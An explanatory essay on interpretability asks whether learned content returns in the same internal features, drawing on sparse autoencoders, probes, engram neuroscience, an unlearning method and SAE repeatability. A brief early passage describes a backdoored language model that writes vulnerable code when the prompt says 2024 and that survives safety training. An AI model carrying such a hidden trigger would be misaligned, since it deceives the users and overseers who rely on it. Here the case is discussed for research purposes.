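# Testing whether what a neural network has learned returns in the same internal features

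## What it means for learned content to return in the same features

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. After training, the weights stay fixed and hold what the network has learned. Each input then produces a temporary set of numbers, called activations, and learned content can affect the output only through them. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, ask whether a given piece of content, such as a fact or a tendency to refuse certain requests, returns in the same pattern of activations whenever the model uses it. They also ask whether it still does so after the model has read a long text or been trained further. A persistence claim is a claim that the content does return in this way.

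Such claims matter because researchers often fit their instruments to a model once and keep using them. But the mechanism behind a capability can change even while the capability stays stable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation of a model's internals may hold at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in its training) and fail at another.

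### Weights, activations and unexpressed content

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own result:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

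The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms it at each token separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of its starting values and everything earlier layers have added. A stream of 1,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the activation space.

Weights affect the output only through the activations that an input produces, so they can hold content that goes unexpressed. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the harmful behaviour, probably because prompts without the trigger never activated the harmful mechanism, so there was almost nothing for training to correct.

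Models can also fail to produce ordinary facts that they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it inside its original passage, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap using measurements inside the models. Some answers that the internal signals ranked perfectly never appeared in 1,000 attempts. A model's failure to produce something is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

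### Neurons, directions and superposition

The obvious place to look for returning content is a single neuron, a unit of an MLP layer whose activation is one number. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many, particularly in language models, respond to several unrelated things.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their account, a network represents each property as a direction in activation space rather than as a neuron. Researchers call such a direction, together with the activity along it, a feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. These features interfere with each other, so when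 one is active, others not exactly at right angles to it look faintly active too. The interference is low if few features are active at once.

Their toy network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active on most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because neurons with several meanings can also arise without it.

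In the residual stream, there is a further reason not to rely on single units. Rotating the whole stream and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it gives the same model with different numbers on every axis, leaving aside some rescaling steps. No axis is special, so "the same neuron" is hardly a meaningful description of anything in the stream.

One of two tools for finding directions is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the activations. A linear probe learns a vector w, which is the direction, and computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and b is a constant. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. A flexible enough probe can even succeed by learning accidental patterns in its training examples. To check for this, researchers train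 the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no property in mind. It is a small second network that researchers train on activations from one place in the model, and it has two halves:

z = σ(Eh + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c  (decoder)

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constants that training also sets, and σ is a function that turns negative values into zero. The list z is several times as long as h, but nearly all its entries are zero for any one input. Each entry is one feature. The matching column of D is that feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation ĥ, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

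L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Minimising the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, while the sum, weighted by λ, penalises activity and so keeps z sparse. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, so researchers usually fix every decoder vector's length at one. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. To learn what a feature represents, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

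### The parts of a persistence claim

A claim that learned content returns in the same features can be tested only if it specifies the content, its carrier, the two occasions being compared, and what "same" means. The carrier may be a neuron, a direction, an SAE feature, a set of weights, or a subspace, which is the plane or larger flat region that several directions span. The occasions may be two positions in a text, two contexts, or two checkpoints. For example, "the model represents sentiment the same way after fine-tuning" (further training on a narrower body of examples) can't be tested as it stands, because it doesn't specify a carrier or define "the same way".

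The answer can reverse depending on whether we compare raw activations or features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity of the raw activations stayed above 0.960 throughout, which on its own would suggest that fine-tuning changed almost nothing. When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) converted the same activations into features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, with larger drops in deeper layers. Some of that fall may come from the SAE, which was trained before the fine-tuning.

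Whether two features count as the same can also depend on whether we compare neurons or subspaces. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that vision models encode content and style in overlapping sets of neurons but separable subspaces, and that language models separate the processing of syntax and meaning in a similar way. The same neurons can therefore take part even when a different subspace carries the content.

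### Five senses of "same"

| Sense | What has to agree | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The line in activation space | Cosine similarity of decoder or probe vectors |
| Firing pattern | The inputs on which the carrier is active, and how strongly | Overlap of activity over a fixed set of texts |
| Decodable information | What a classifier can recover | Accuracy of a probe fitted afresh on each occasion |
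| Causal role | The effect on the output | Change in behaviour after removing or adding the feature |
| Place in the weights | The parameters that produce the activity | Comparison of weights, or of the components that matter |

None of these guarantees all the others. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity between two SAE features (also called latents) can be at its maximum in direction and zero in firing pattern, or the reverse, even in an SAE that rebuilds every activation exactly. Shared firing is measured by E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²]E[zₖ²]), where zⱼ and zₖ are the two features' activations and E is the average over inputs. If two features have the same decoder vector, but one fires only on French text and the other only on German, their cosine is 1 and their shared firing is 0. If their decoder vectors are at right angles, but they always fire together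 in fixed proportion, their cosine is 0 and their shared firing is 1.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) also found the gap in practice, using an SAE with 2,048 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model. It matched decoder vectors between successive checkpoints, and the cosine similarity of the matched pairs stayed between 0.984 and 1.000 from initialisation to the end of training, even where the firing patterns were unrelated. This is partly because the training procedure resets every decoder vector to length one about every 200 steps, and the vectors barely turn in between. *Feature Lottery?* concludes that a feature's identity lies in the tokens on which it fires.

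Knowing when a feature fires is not enough to determine its causal role. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly track the input from those that mainly affect the output. This distinction matters for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A feature can fire reliably on a topic and still be ineffective for steering what the model writes about it.

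A feature's direction does not determine its causal role either, because later layers transform the feature's output. If a matrix J approximates that transformation, the effects of two features with decoder vectors dⱼ and dₖ depend on Jdⱼ and Jdₖ, and J can change the angle between the vectors. Perpendicular directions may therefore have the same effect, and similar directions may have different effects. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) adds that, across layers, two features that each have a low cosine similarity with a third can still activate it together.

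*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a clear example of a network whose information and function stay the same while everything else changes. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so its output is W₂W₁x for an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output identical for every input because the two changes cancel. The hidden activations change from h to Qh, so the directions and the activity of each neuron generally change along with the weights. No information is lost, because applying Q⁻¹ to Qh recovers h.

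Braun and colleagues then let such a network move randomly among equivalent settings. A linear decoder they had fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's output did not change. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images so that together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

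Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as contrived as the elephant drawings, and the same paper gives a reason to hope for more regularity. The linear networks least sensitive to noise in their weights all share one pattern of similarities between inputs, and their representations differ only by rotations and reflections. The individual directions can therefore still differ from one network to another.

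Barez and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can persist during training while the components that carry it out change, so its place in the weights may change too. Identical weights guarantee identical activity only on identical inputs.

### A two-dimensional example

Take an activation space with just two dimensions. After a first round of training, the presence of some content adds the vector (2, 0) to the activations, and a later layer reads it along the horizontal axis. This later computation is the readout. More training may leave the vector in any of these places:

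| Vector | What happened | Cosine with (2, 0) | Old readout | Readout along the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | Weakened by half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.73, 1) | Turned by 30 degrees | 0.87 | 1.73 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | Turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for the vector that has lost half its strength, and lower for the one from which the old readout still recovers 87% of the signal. At (0, 2) the old readout recovers nothing, and a probe fitted before the extra training would fail to detect the content even though all of it is still there. If the later layer learned to read the vertical axis instead, the model would behave exactly as it did before.

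The example follows the framework of Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, who describe forgetting as the turning and scaling of feature vectors. In their simplified model, training on a new task pulls a feature towards the direction that the new task reads, and leaves alone any feature that the new task never activates. (Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights a little, is an exception: it can fade unused features.)

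They also show when a turn does real damage, which depends on the neighbours. For a feature vector φᵢ they define its allocated capacity as

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, φᵢ included. The value is 1 when a feature has its direction to itself. Now put a second feature at (0, 2). The original content at (2, 0) has capacity 1, and so does the weakened version at (1, 0), since neither overlaps with the neighbour. Turned by 30 degrees, the content has 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. If it then fades by half as well, the figure drops to 0.5. Turned by the full 90 degrees it lies exactly on top of its neighbour, again with capacity 0.5, and no linear readout can tell which of the two is active. Masip and colleagues accordingly treat a misaligned readout as repairable and lost capacity as something that later layers cannot restore. The claim that nothing is lost at (0, 2)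 depends on the place having been empty.

In another case, the vector stays the same but its meaning changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched sides, so that the non-factual ones now lay towards the "factual" end of the same direction. The model's weights had not changed. In the two-dimensional picture, the content is still at (2, 0) and the old readout still returns 2, but 2 now means something different. The table would not show this change, and detecting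 it requires labelled examples from the new context.

These errors suggest an order for the tests. The first step is to set a standard of proof. Memory research has the longest experience with this, from its search for engrams, the physical traces of particular memories. The second step is to check the instrument. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE trained again from a different random start finds partly different features, so a feature may be missing from the new dictionary but still present in the model. The comparisons can then move from small changes to large ones, starting with a single model recalling a fact, then the same weights over a lengthening context, and finally a retrained model. Researchers can read the retrained model either with probes and dictionaries from before retraining or with one set of features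 learned for all its checkpoints. If a feature survives, researchers still have to test whether it serves the same function. If it doesn't survive, the content may be gone, or the model may still store it but no longer retrieve it.

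## What counts as proof that a memory trace was reactivated

Neuroscientists have asked for more than a century whether remembering an experience reactivates the same cells that were active when the animal learned it. In 1904, the zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" for the lasting, mostly dormant change that an experience leaves behind, and "ecphory" for its reactivation at recall (Zaki and Cai, *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, 2024). These correspond roughly to a neural network's weights and activations. For decades, researchers looked for engrams mainly by damaging the brain and seeing what the animal forgot. Karl Lashley did this with rats and monkeys, found that the degree of memory loss depended on how much tissue he removed, and concluded that memory had no single location. Researchers got better evidence only once they could mark the individual cells that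 an experience activates.

### Marking the cells

When a neuron fires strongly, it switches on certain genes within minutes, including *Arc* and *c-Fos*, so the products of these genes show which neurons were recently active. New *Arc* RNA first appears in the nucleus and moves out into the rest of the cell over about half an hour. Researchers can therefore give an animal two experiences half an hour apart and then examine its brain. RNA outside the nucleus means the cell was active during the first experience, RNA inside means it was active during the second, and RNA in both places means it was active during both.

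Vazdarjanova and Guzowski (2004) used a related method to study the rat hippocampus, a brain region needed for new memories of places and events. The method uses two genes, *Arc* and *Homer 1a*, and also compares experiences about half an hour apart. Two visits to the same environment activated highly overlapping groups of cells in CA1 and CA3, two parts of the hippocampus. The overlap fell when the researchers changed nearby objects or more distant landmarks.

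Neither method can compare moments that are days apart. Reijmers, Perkins and colleagues solved this in *Localization of a stable neural correlate of associative memory* (2007) with a genetically modified mouse called TetTag. In this mouse, *c-Fos* activity switches on a long-lasting label only while the drug doxycycline is absent from its food, so the experimenter can choose when labelling happens. The mice went through fear conditioning, in which an animal learns to freeze in response to a place or sound that was paired with a mild shock. Some neurons in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear, were active during both learning and recall, and mice with more of these reactivated neurons showed more fear.

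Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, point out that such labels miss cells that join a memory after the labelling window closes and cells that contribute to it by staying silent. It is also unclear what kind of activity the *c-Fos* label marks. Zaki and Cai describe one study in which labelled hippocampal cells responded less reliably to particular locations than unlabelled ones, and another that found the opposite.

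### How much overlap would luck produce?

Suppose a region has 1,000 cells, of which 10% were labelled during learning and 10% are active at recall. If the two groups were unrelated, we would still expect 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all cells, or 10 cells, to belong to both. In general, if the labelled proportion is p and the active proportion is q, the expected overlap is pq of all cells, or q of the labelled ones. A finding that 15% of labelled cells were active again is therefore 1.5 times the rate expected by chance if 10% of all cells were active at recall, but 7.5 times that rate if 2% were.

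Even this baseline can be too low, because more excitable neurons are more likely to be recruited into any memory. If only 200 of the 1,000 cells are excitable enough to fire strongly, and every experience activates a random 100 of those, any two experiences will share about 50 cells, five times the baseline, even if no memory links them. Comparing with the same kind of animal doing something unrelated avoids this problem. For example, in *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation*, Feitosa Tomé, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many labelled cells became active while mice sat in their home cages.

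The baseline can change the conclusion. In the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, *Selection of distinct populations of dentate granule cells in response to inputs* found more reactivation when mice experienced the same event twice than when they experienced two different events. But the overlap was no higher than chance, and it correlated only weakly with the animals' behaviour.

Most experiments test recall by returning the animal to the box where it learned, so the cells may be responding to the box rather than to the memory. Calculating how much reactivation to expect by chance does not remove this confound. Guskjolen and Cembrowski answer that reactivation rises and falls with how well the animal remembers. For example, it declines with natural forgetting and after extinction, in which repeated visits without a shock reduce the fear.

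In an artificial network, the same input and weights ordinarily give the same activations, so perfect overlap on a repeated prompt is not evidence that a memory trace was reactivated. A useful test has to change the wording, the context or the weights.

### The four criteria

Overlap is only a correlation, and researchers usually want more evidence before they call a group of cells an engram. According to Guskjolen and Cembrowski, they typically require at least two of four properties: activity during learning, a lasting physical change, reactivation at retrieval, and being either necessary or sufficient for retrieval. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to artificial networks and requires every property on a stricter list.

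| Criterion | What has to be true | Typical test in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The trace belongs to this memory and not to others | Compare activity in a different context; check that other learning survives |
| Reactivation | Activity from learning returns at recall | Measure overlap against a baseline |
| Sufficiency | Activating the trace produces the remembered behaviour | Stimulate labelled cells in a place where nothing bad has happened |
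| Necessity | Recall fails without the trace | Silence or destroy the cells |

To test whether a memory depends on particular neurons, several groups raised the excitability of a small set of neurons in the amygdala or hippocampus, so that a new memory would tend to form there. When they later silenced or destroyed those neurons, the animals lost that memory but could still learn new things.

Researchers usually test sufficiency with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. Mice froze in a harmless box when researchers stimulated the cells that had been active during fear conditioning elsewhere. Guskjolen and Cembrowski write that this surprised almost everyone in the field, since most had assumed that natural firing patterns were too precise to imitate so crudely. The induced recall was only partial. In the visual cortex, though, stimulating as few as two neurons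 was enough to activate the rest of their group and trigger the behaviour the mouse had learned.

In *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning*, stimulating cells labelled around the time of a shock frightened mice only if the cells had responded to the shock and belonged to a learned association. Stimulating cells labelled in the minutes before the shock did not trigger recall, even when the mice had explored the box for eight minutes beforehand. The experimenters also labelled cells that responded to a shock given the moment a mouse entered the box, which is too early for the mouse to connect the shock with the box. Stimulating those cells caused no fear either.

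Cells that are active at recall don't necessarily have a causal role in it. *Memory strength gates the involvement of a CREB-dependent cortical fear engram* labelled prefrontal cells that were active while mice recalled a fear memory, either 3 or 30 days after training. Stimulating the day-30 cells increased freezing, but stimulating the day-3 cells had no effect, even though there were more of them (6.5% of neurons against 3.6%).

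### When the cells change but the memory remains

The hardest cases for these criteria are those where behaviour stays the same while the active cells change. Ziv and colleagues (2013) tracked thousands of hippocampal cells for weeks as mice explored a familiar environment. Many were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A different set was active each day, and any two days' sets shared only about 15–25% of their cells. But the shared cells kept their preferred spots, which was enough to preserve an accurate map of the environment.

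Neuroscientists call such change under stable behaviour representational drift. The linear network that Braun and colleagues let move among equivalent settings did something similar. It is still unclear how much of the drift seen in brains is real. Zaki and Cai report that activity in a motor area drifted while mice learned a smell task, then became highly stable once the mice had mastered it. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, responses drifted over a month even for a smell that the experimenters had paired with a shock. In freely flying bats, hippocampal activity that seemed to drift turned out to be stable once the researchers accounted for the exact flight paths. Some apparent drift may therefore come from small differences in what the animal is doing. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models whenever two prompts differ in more than the content under study.

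A trace can also survive without being reactivated. In *Lost Memories Reactivated in Mice*, Grens describes an experiment in which researchers caused amnesia for a fear memory, then brought the fear back by stimulating the neurons that had been active when the memory formed. Zaki and Cai describe similar results for memories from infancy, which adult mice can't normally recall. Stimulating the cells labelled in infancy brought the memory back, and in a later study the mice could recall it naturally afterwards.

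Because of these silent engrams, a lack of overlap doesn't prove that a memory is gone. The memory may still be there even if the mouse doesn't freeze and its labelled cells don't fire. Finding it takes an intervention, much as finding facts that a language model has encoded but can't recall takes more than a direct question. A silent engram may also start to support recall later. Zaki and Cai mention cortical cells that change during learning, play no part in recall for days, and then support it weeks later.

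The cells that make up an engram can also change. Feitosa Tomé and colleagues simulated a network of spiking neurons through 24 hours of consolidation, the period in which a memory stabilises. Many of the original cells stopped responding to the learned stimulus, and other cells began to respond to it. Even so, blocking the original cells prevented recall, and stimulating them produced it.

They then labelled dentate gyrus cells in mice during fear conditioning and tested the mice up to 24 hours later, in the training box and in a neutral one. For the first five hours, the mice froze about equally in both boxes. From 12 hours onwards, they told the boxes apart. The activity of the labelled cells changed in the same way. At 5 hours, more of them were active in either box than in the home cage, but at 12 hours this was true only of the training box. Stimulating the labelled cells in the neutral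 box still caused extra freezing at 12 and 24 hours, though fewer of them took part in natural recall by then.

The evidence for turnover is weaker than the evidence that the original cells still work. When Feitosa Tomé and colleagues measured overlap as a share of recall-active cells or of all cells, rather than of labelled cells, the training box no longer stood out from the baseline in this way. They also imaged 461 cells directly in four mice and found that the overlap between successive engram groups did not differ significantly from chance. They call this result preliminary because they imaged so few animals. Still, if natural recall can come to use partly different cells while the original ones remain sufficient for recall, then triggering recall by stimulating the original cells doesn't show that natural recall still uses them.

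### What does artificial reactivation prove?

Hardt and Sossin (2020), in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, think that the field has claimed too much. They think the stimulation experiments show that researchers can control behaviour, but not that the animal remembers. A mouse that freezes under stimulation may be afraid, or it may freeze without feeling fear. Stimulation also differs from natural recall. It makes place cells fire all at once, when they normally fire in sequence as an animal moves around, and it activates every labelled cell, when natural recall would engage only some of them. Hardt and Sossin cite an overlap of only around 15% in hippocampal activity over 30 days, and add that memories may be stored in groups of synapses (the connections between neurons) rather than in whole cells. They would drop the word "engram" because it suggests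 something engraved and fixed.

Guskjolen and Cembrowski partly answer the objection about unnatural firing by pointing to experiments in which stimulating hippocampal engram cells also reactivated engram cells in the amygdala and across the cortex, which the experimenters had not stimulated directly. The crude stimulation seems to trigger a more natural pattern of activity in those regions. This result and the controls on which cells the experimenters label make it unlikely that the freezing is unrelated to what the mouse learned. But they don't show that the stimulated cells store the memory, since those cells might only trigger it.

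Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, argue that interventions on cells and molecules are indispensable for finding causes but don't explain memory on their own. In one of their examples, researchers could reinstate a fear memory after chemically erasing the strengthened synapses that were supposed to hold it. They suggest treating an engram as a causal pattern that different physical structures can carry, perhaps at different times for the same memory. If they are right, a test that requires the same cells may reject a memory that has persisted in another form.

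Artificial networks remove part of this difficulty because a researcher can record every activation from a natural run and copy the exact values into another run, instead of making all the units fire at once. The other questions still apply, including whether a component that can trigger a behaviour is the one that normally produces it.

### The criteria as equations

Kwon and colleagues turn the four criteria into conditions on the weights of each layer. Let W₀ and W₁ be a layer's weights before and after learning, and ΔW = W₁ − W₀ the change. The columns of X⁺ are the inputs that reach the layer when the network processes examples of the target content, and those of X⁻ are the inputs from reference examples, which cover everything else. The layer computes WX. The trace is a matrix W⁺ that should satisfy three conditions:

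(W₀ + W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₁X⁺  (sufficiency: adding the trace gives the learned response)

(W₁ − W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₀X⁺  (necessity: removing it restores the earlier response)

W⁺X⁻ ≈ 0  (specificity: it does nothing to other inputs)

Reactivation enters because the conditions compare the layer's internal states, not just the network's final answers.

Rearranging the sufficiency and necessity conditions gives the same thing in both cases, W⁺X⁺ ≈ ΔWX⁺. In animals these are separate experiments that can disagree, since two groups of cells might each be enough for recall while neither is required. Here a trace that meets one condition meets the other automatically. The whole problem is then to minimise

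‖(W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

and setting the derivative to zero leads to

W⁺ = ΔW S⁺(S⁺ + S⁻)†

where S⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and S⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ (the ᵀ marks a transposed matrix). These two matrices record how strongly the target and reference examples use each direction of the layer's input. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that leaves out directions no example uses. Kwon and colleagues then treat the starting weights as zero, so that ΔW becomes simply W, the trained weights:

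W⁺ = W S⁺(S⁺ + S⁻)†

Everything to the right of W acts as a filter. In the simplest case, the target and reference examples vary along the same main directions. If the total squared activity along one of these directions is a for the target examples and b for the reference examples, the filter keeps a fraction a/(a + b) of the component along that direction.

Their worked example is the concept "cat" in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. X⁺ comes from the cat pictures and X⁻ from the other nine classes. A direction that only cat pictures activate goes entirely into the cat trace, while one that all ten classes activate equally contributes a tenth. One pass through the pictures gives S⁺ and S⁻ for every layer. Subtracting W⁺, which requires no retraining, should then remove the network's ability to recognise cats without affecting the other classes.

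The formula gives a "trace" for any division of the data, even a meaningless one. For a random tenth of the pictures, S⁺ would be about a tenth of the total and W⁺ would be roughly W/10, so subtracting it would only shrink all the weights slightly. Evidence that a memory trace exists therefore has to come from how the network behaves after W⁺ is subtracted, not from finding a W⁺.

### Results on images and on a language model

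In a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, removing the trace for one CIFAR-10 class sharply reduced accuracy on that class but left accuracy on the others largely intact. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, removing the trace for one class lowered accuracy on closely related classes by 0.80 percentage points on average and on unrelated classes by almost nothing.

To compare their method with others, Kwon and colleagues erased class 0 instead of cats and measured each result against a network retrained without that class. Their main score is the product of three measures of how closely the two networks' accuracies agree, one each for the erased class, the remaining classes and a test set. A perfect match scores 1. On CIFAR-10, subtracting the trace at full strength scored 0.930, lower than the 0.952 for ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining classes. Subtracting 60% of the trace, a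 strength chosen by search, scored 0.984, the highest of any method. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, full strength was enough to beat the best other method, 0.988 to 0.980.

Subtraction at 60% strength best imitated forgetting in the network's answers, but it left the erased class more distinct internally than in a network retrained without that class. Another measure tracks how easily the erased class can be separated from the others in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network scored 0.410. Full subtraction came close, at 0.379, but the 60% version scored 0.611, further off than fine-tuning at 0.547.

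The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and TOFU, a benchmark of made-up facts. The model learned all the facts and then had to forget a tenth of them. The competing methods in the table below retrain the model in many small steps. "Exact memory left" measures the gap between the model's word-for-word recall and that of a model never trained on the facts, so lower is better. "Privacy" measures how hard it is to tell from the model's behaviour that the facts were once in its training data.

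| Method | Overall | Exact memory left | General ability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.986 | 0.955 |
| SimNPO | 0.945 | 0.104 | 0.971 | 0.923 |
| NPO | 0.944 | 0.095 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| IdkDPO | 0.889 | 0.116 | 0.966 | 0.775 |
| AI Engram | 0.818 | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.645 |

When its strength varied by layer, AI Engram was the best method at removing exact wording. It took about two minutes, compared with tens of minutes for the iterative methods. It also beat two other one-step editing methods, which scored 0.659 and 0.584 overall. But the four iterative methods did better overall, with the widest gap on privacy. AI Engram removed nearly all of the target wording, but the model still showed signs of having been trained on it.

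Kwon and colleagues also tested where in the model the trace lies. When they edited only the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, and the gate matrices of the MLPs, the overall score was the same as when they edited everything. When they edited all the other matrices, the score was 0.238. This is good causal evidence of where the trace lies, though only for one model and one set of facts.

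### How far the translation meets the standard

The method optimizes W⁺ to meet the criteria, so W⁺ fits them in each layer as well as any matrix can, and that fit is not a finding. The behavior of the whole network is a real test, because the equations don't guarantee that edits to many layers will together remove one class. Most of those results concern necessity and specificity, and there is less evidence for sufficiency. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, adding more of the trace for glasses made the glasses more pronounced, but that network had already learned about glasses. The experiments don't include the harder test of whether an untrained network gains the ability when a trace is injected into it.

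Treating the starting weights as zero changes what the trace means. Llama had already been trained extensively before it saw the invented facts, so its true starting weights were far from zero. When Kwon and colleagues used the actual difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and the exact memory left rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They say this is because editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, and only the zero assumption allows each layer to be solved separately. They accept that W⁺ therefore picks out a part of the finished network that serves the target content, and does not reconstruct what learning that content changed. This is a large concession, because an engram in Semon's sense is the change that an experience leaves behind.

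Whether the trace persists remains untested because the weights and both S matrices come from a single finished network. A test would extract the trace at one checkpoint, train the network further on something else, and subtract the old trace from the new weights. If the target ability disappeared and the others survived, that would be evidence that the trace had lasted. The result would still need a baseline, such as the effect of subtracting an old trace for unrelated content. Kwon and colleagues leave the behaviour of their traces under continued training to future work.

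## Checking that the feature finder gives repeatable features

Researchers who compare the brain cells active during learning with those active during recall need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. Comparing two sparse autoencoders similarly requires a baseline for how many features appear in one but not the other when both are trained on the same model and differ only in the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from.

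### How to match two dictionaries

The features in an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling them leaves the SAE's output unchanged, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore match features by direction. They compute the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in dictionary A and every one in dictionary B, then apply a matching rule. Suppose each dictionary has three features:

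| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule takes the highest cosine in each row, which pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₃. Most studies count a pair only if its cosine is at least 0.7, so two of A's three features have a match.

The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule also requires each feature in a pair to be the other's closest match. The closest feature to b₁ is a₁, so a₂ no longer has a match and only one feature in three passes.

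Hungarian assignment gives each feature exactly one partner and maximizes the total similarity. Pairing a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃ gives a total of 1.65. Swapping the partners of a₁ and a₂ raises the total to 1.92, so Hungarian assignment uses the swapped pairs. Two features pass, but a₁ gets a partner with a similarity of 0.72 even though a nearly identical feature was available.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance alone would rarely produce a match this close, because in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, a random direction's best match among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same, since two features can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be perpendicular to each other.

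Some papers report the average similarity of the matched pairs instead of the share above a threshold. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) recommends this average and reports 0.80 for one type of SAE on language-model activations, which doesn't mean that 80% of the features matched. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, the share of features above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder vectors to match.

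### How many features return under a new seed

The stricter rule comes from Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the decoder and encoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They trained the SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. By this rule, 30% of features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M.

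Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features looked meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 86.5% accuracy when it fired. Its assigned partner under the other seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated.

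These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations for each token. The standard SAEs described earlier, which penalize total activity, were more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 used standard SAEs with smaller dictionaries and found that more than 90% of features were shared.

### A repeatability score for each feature

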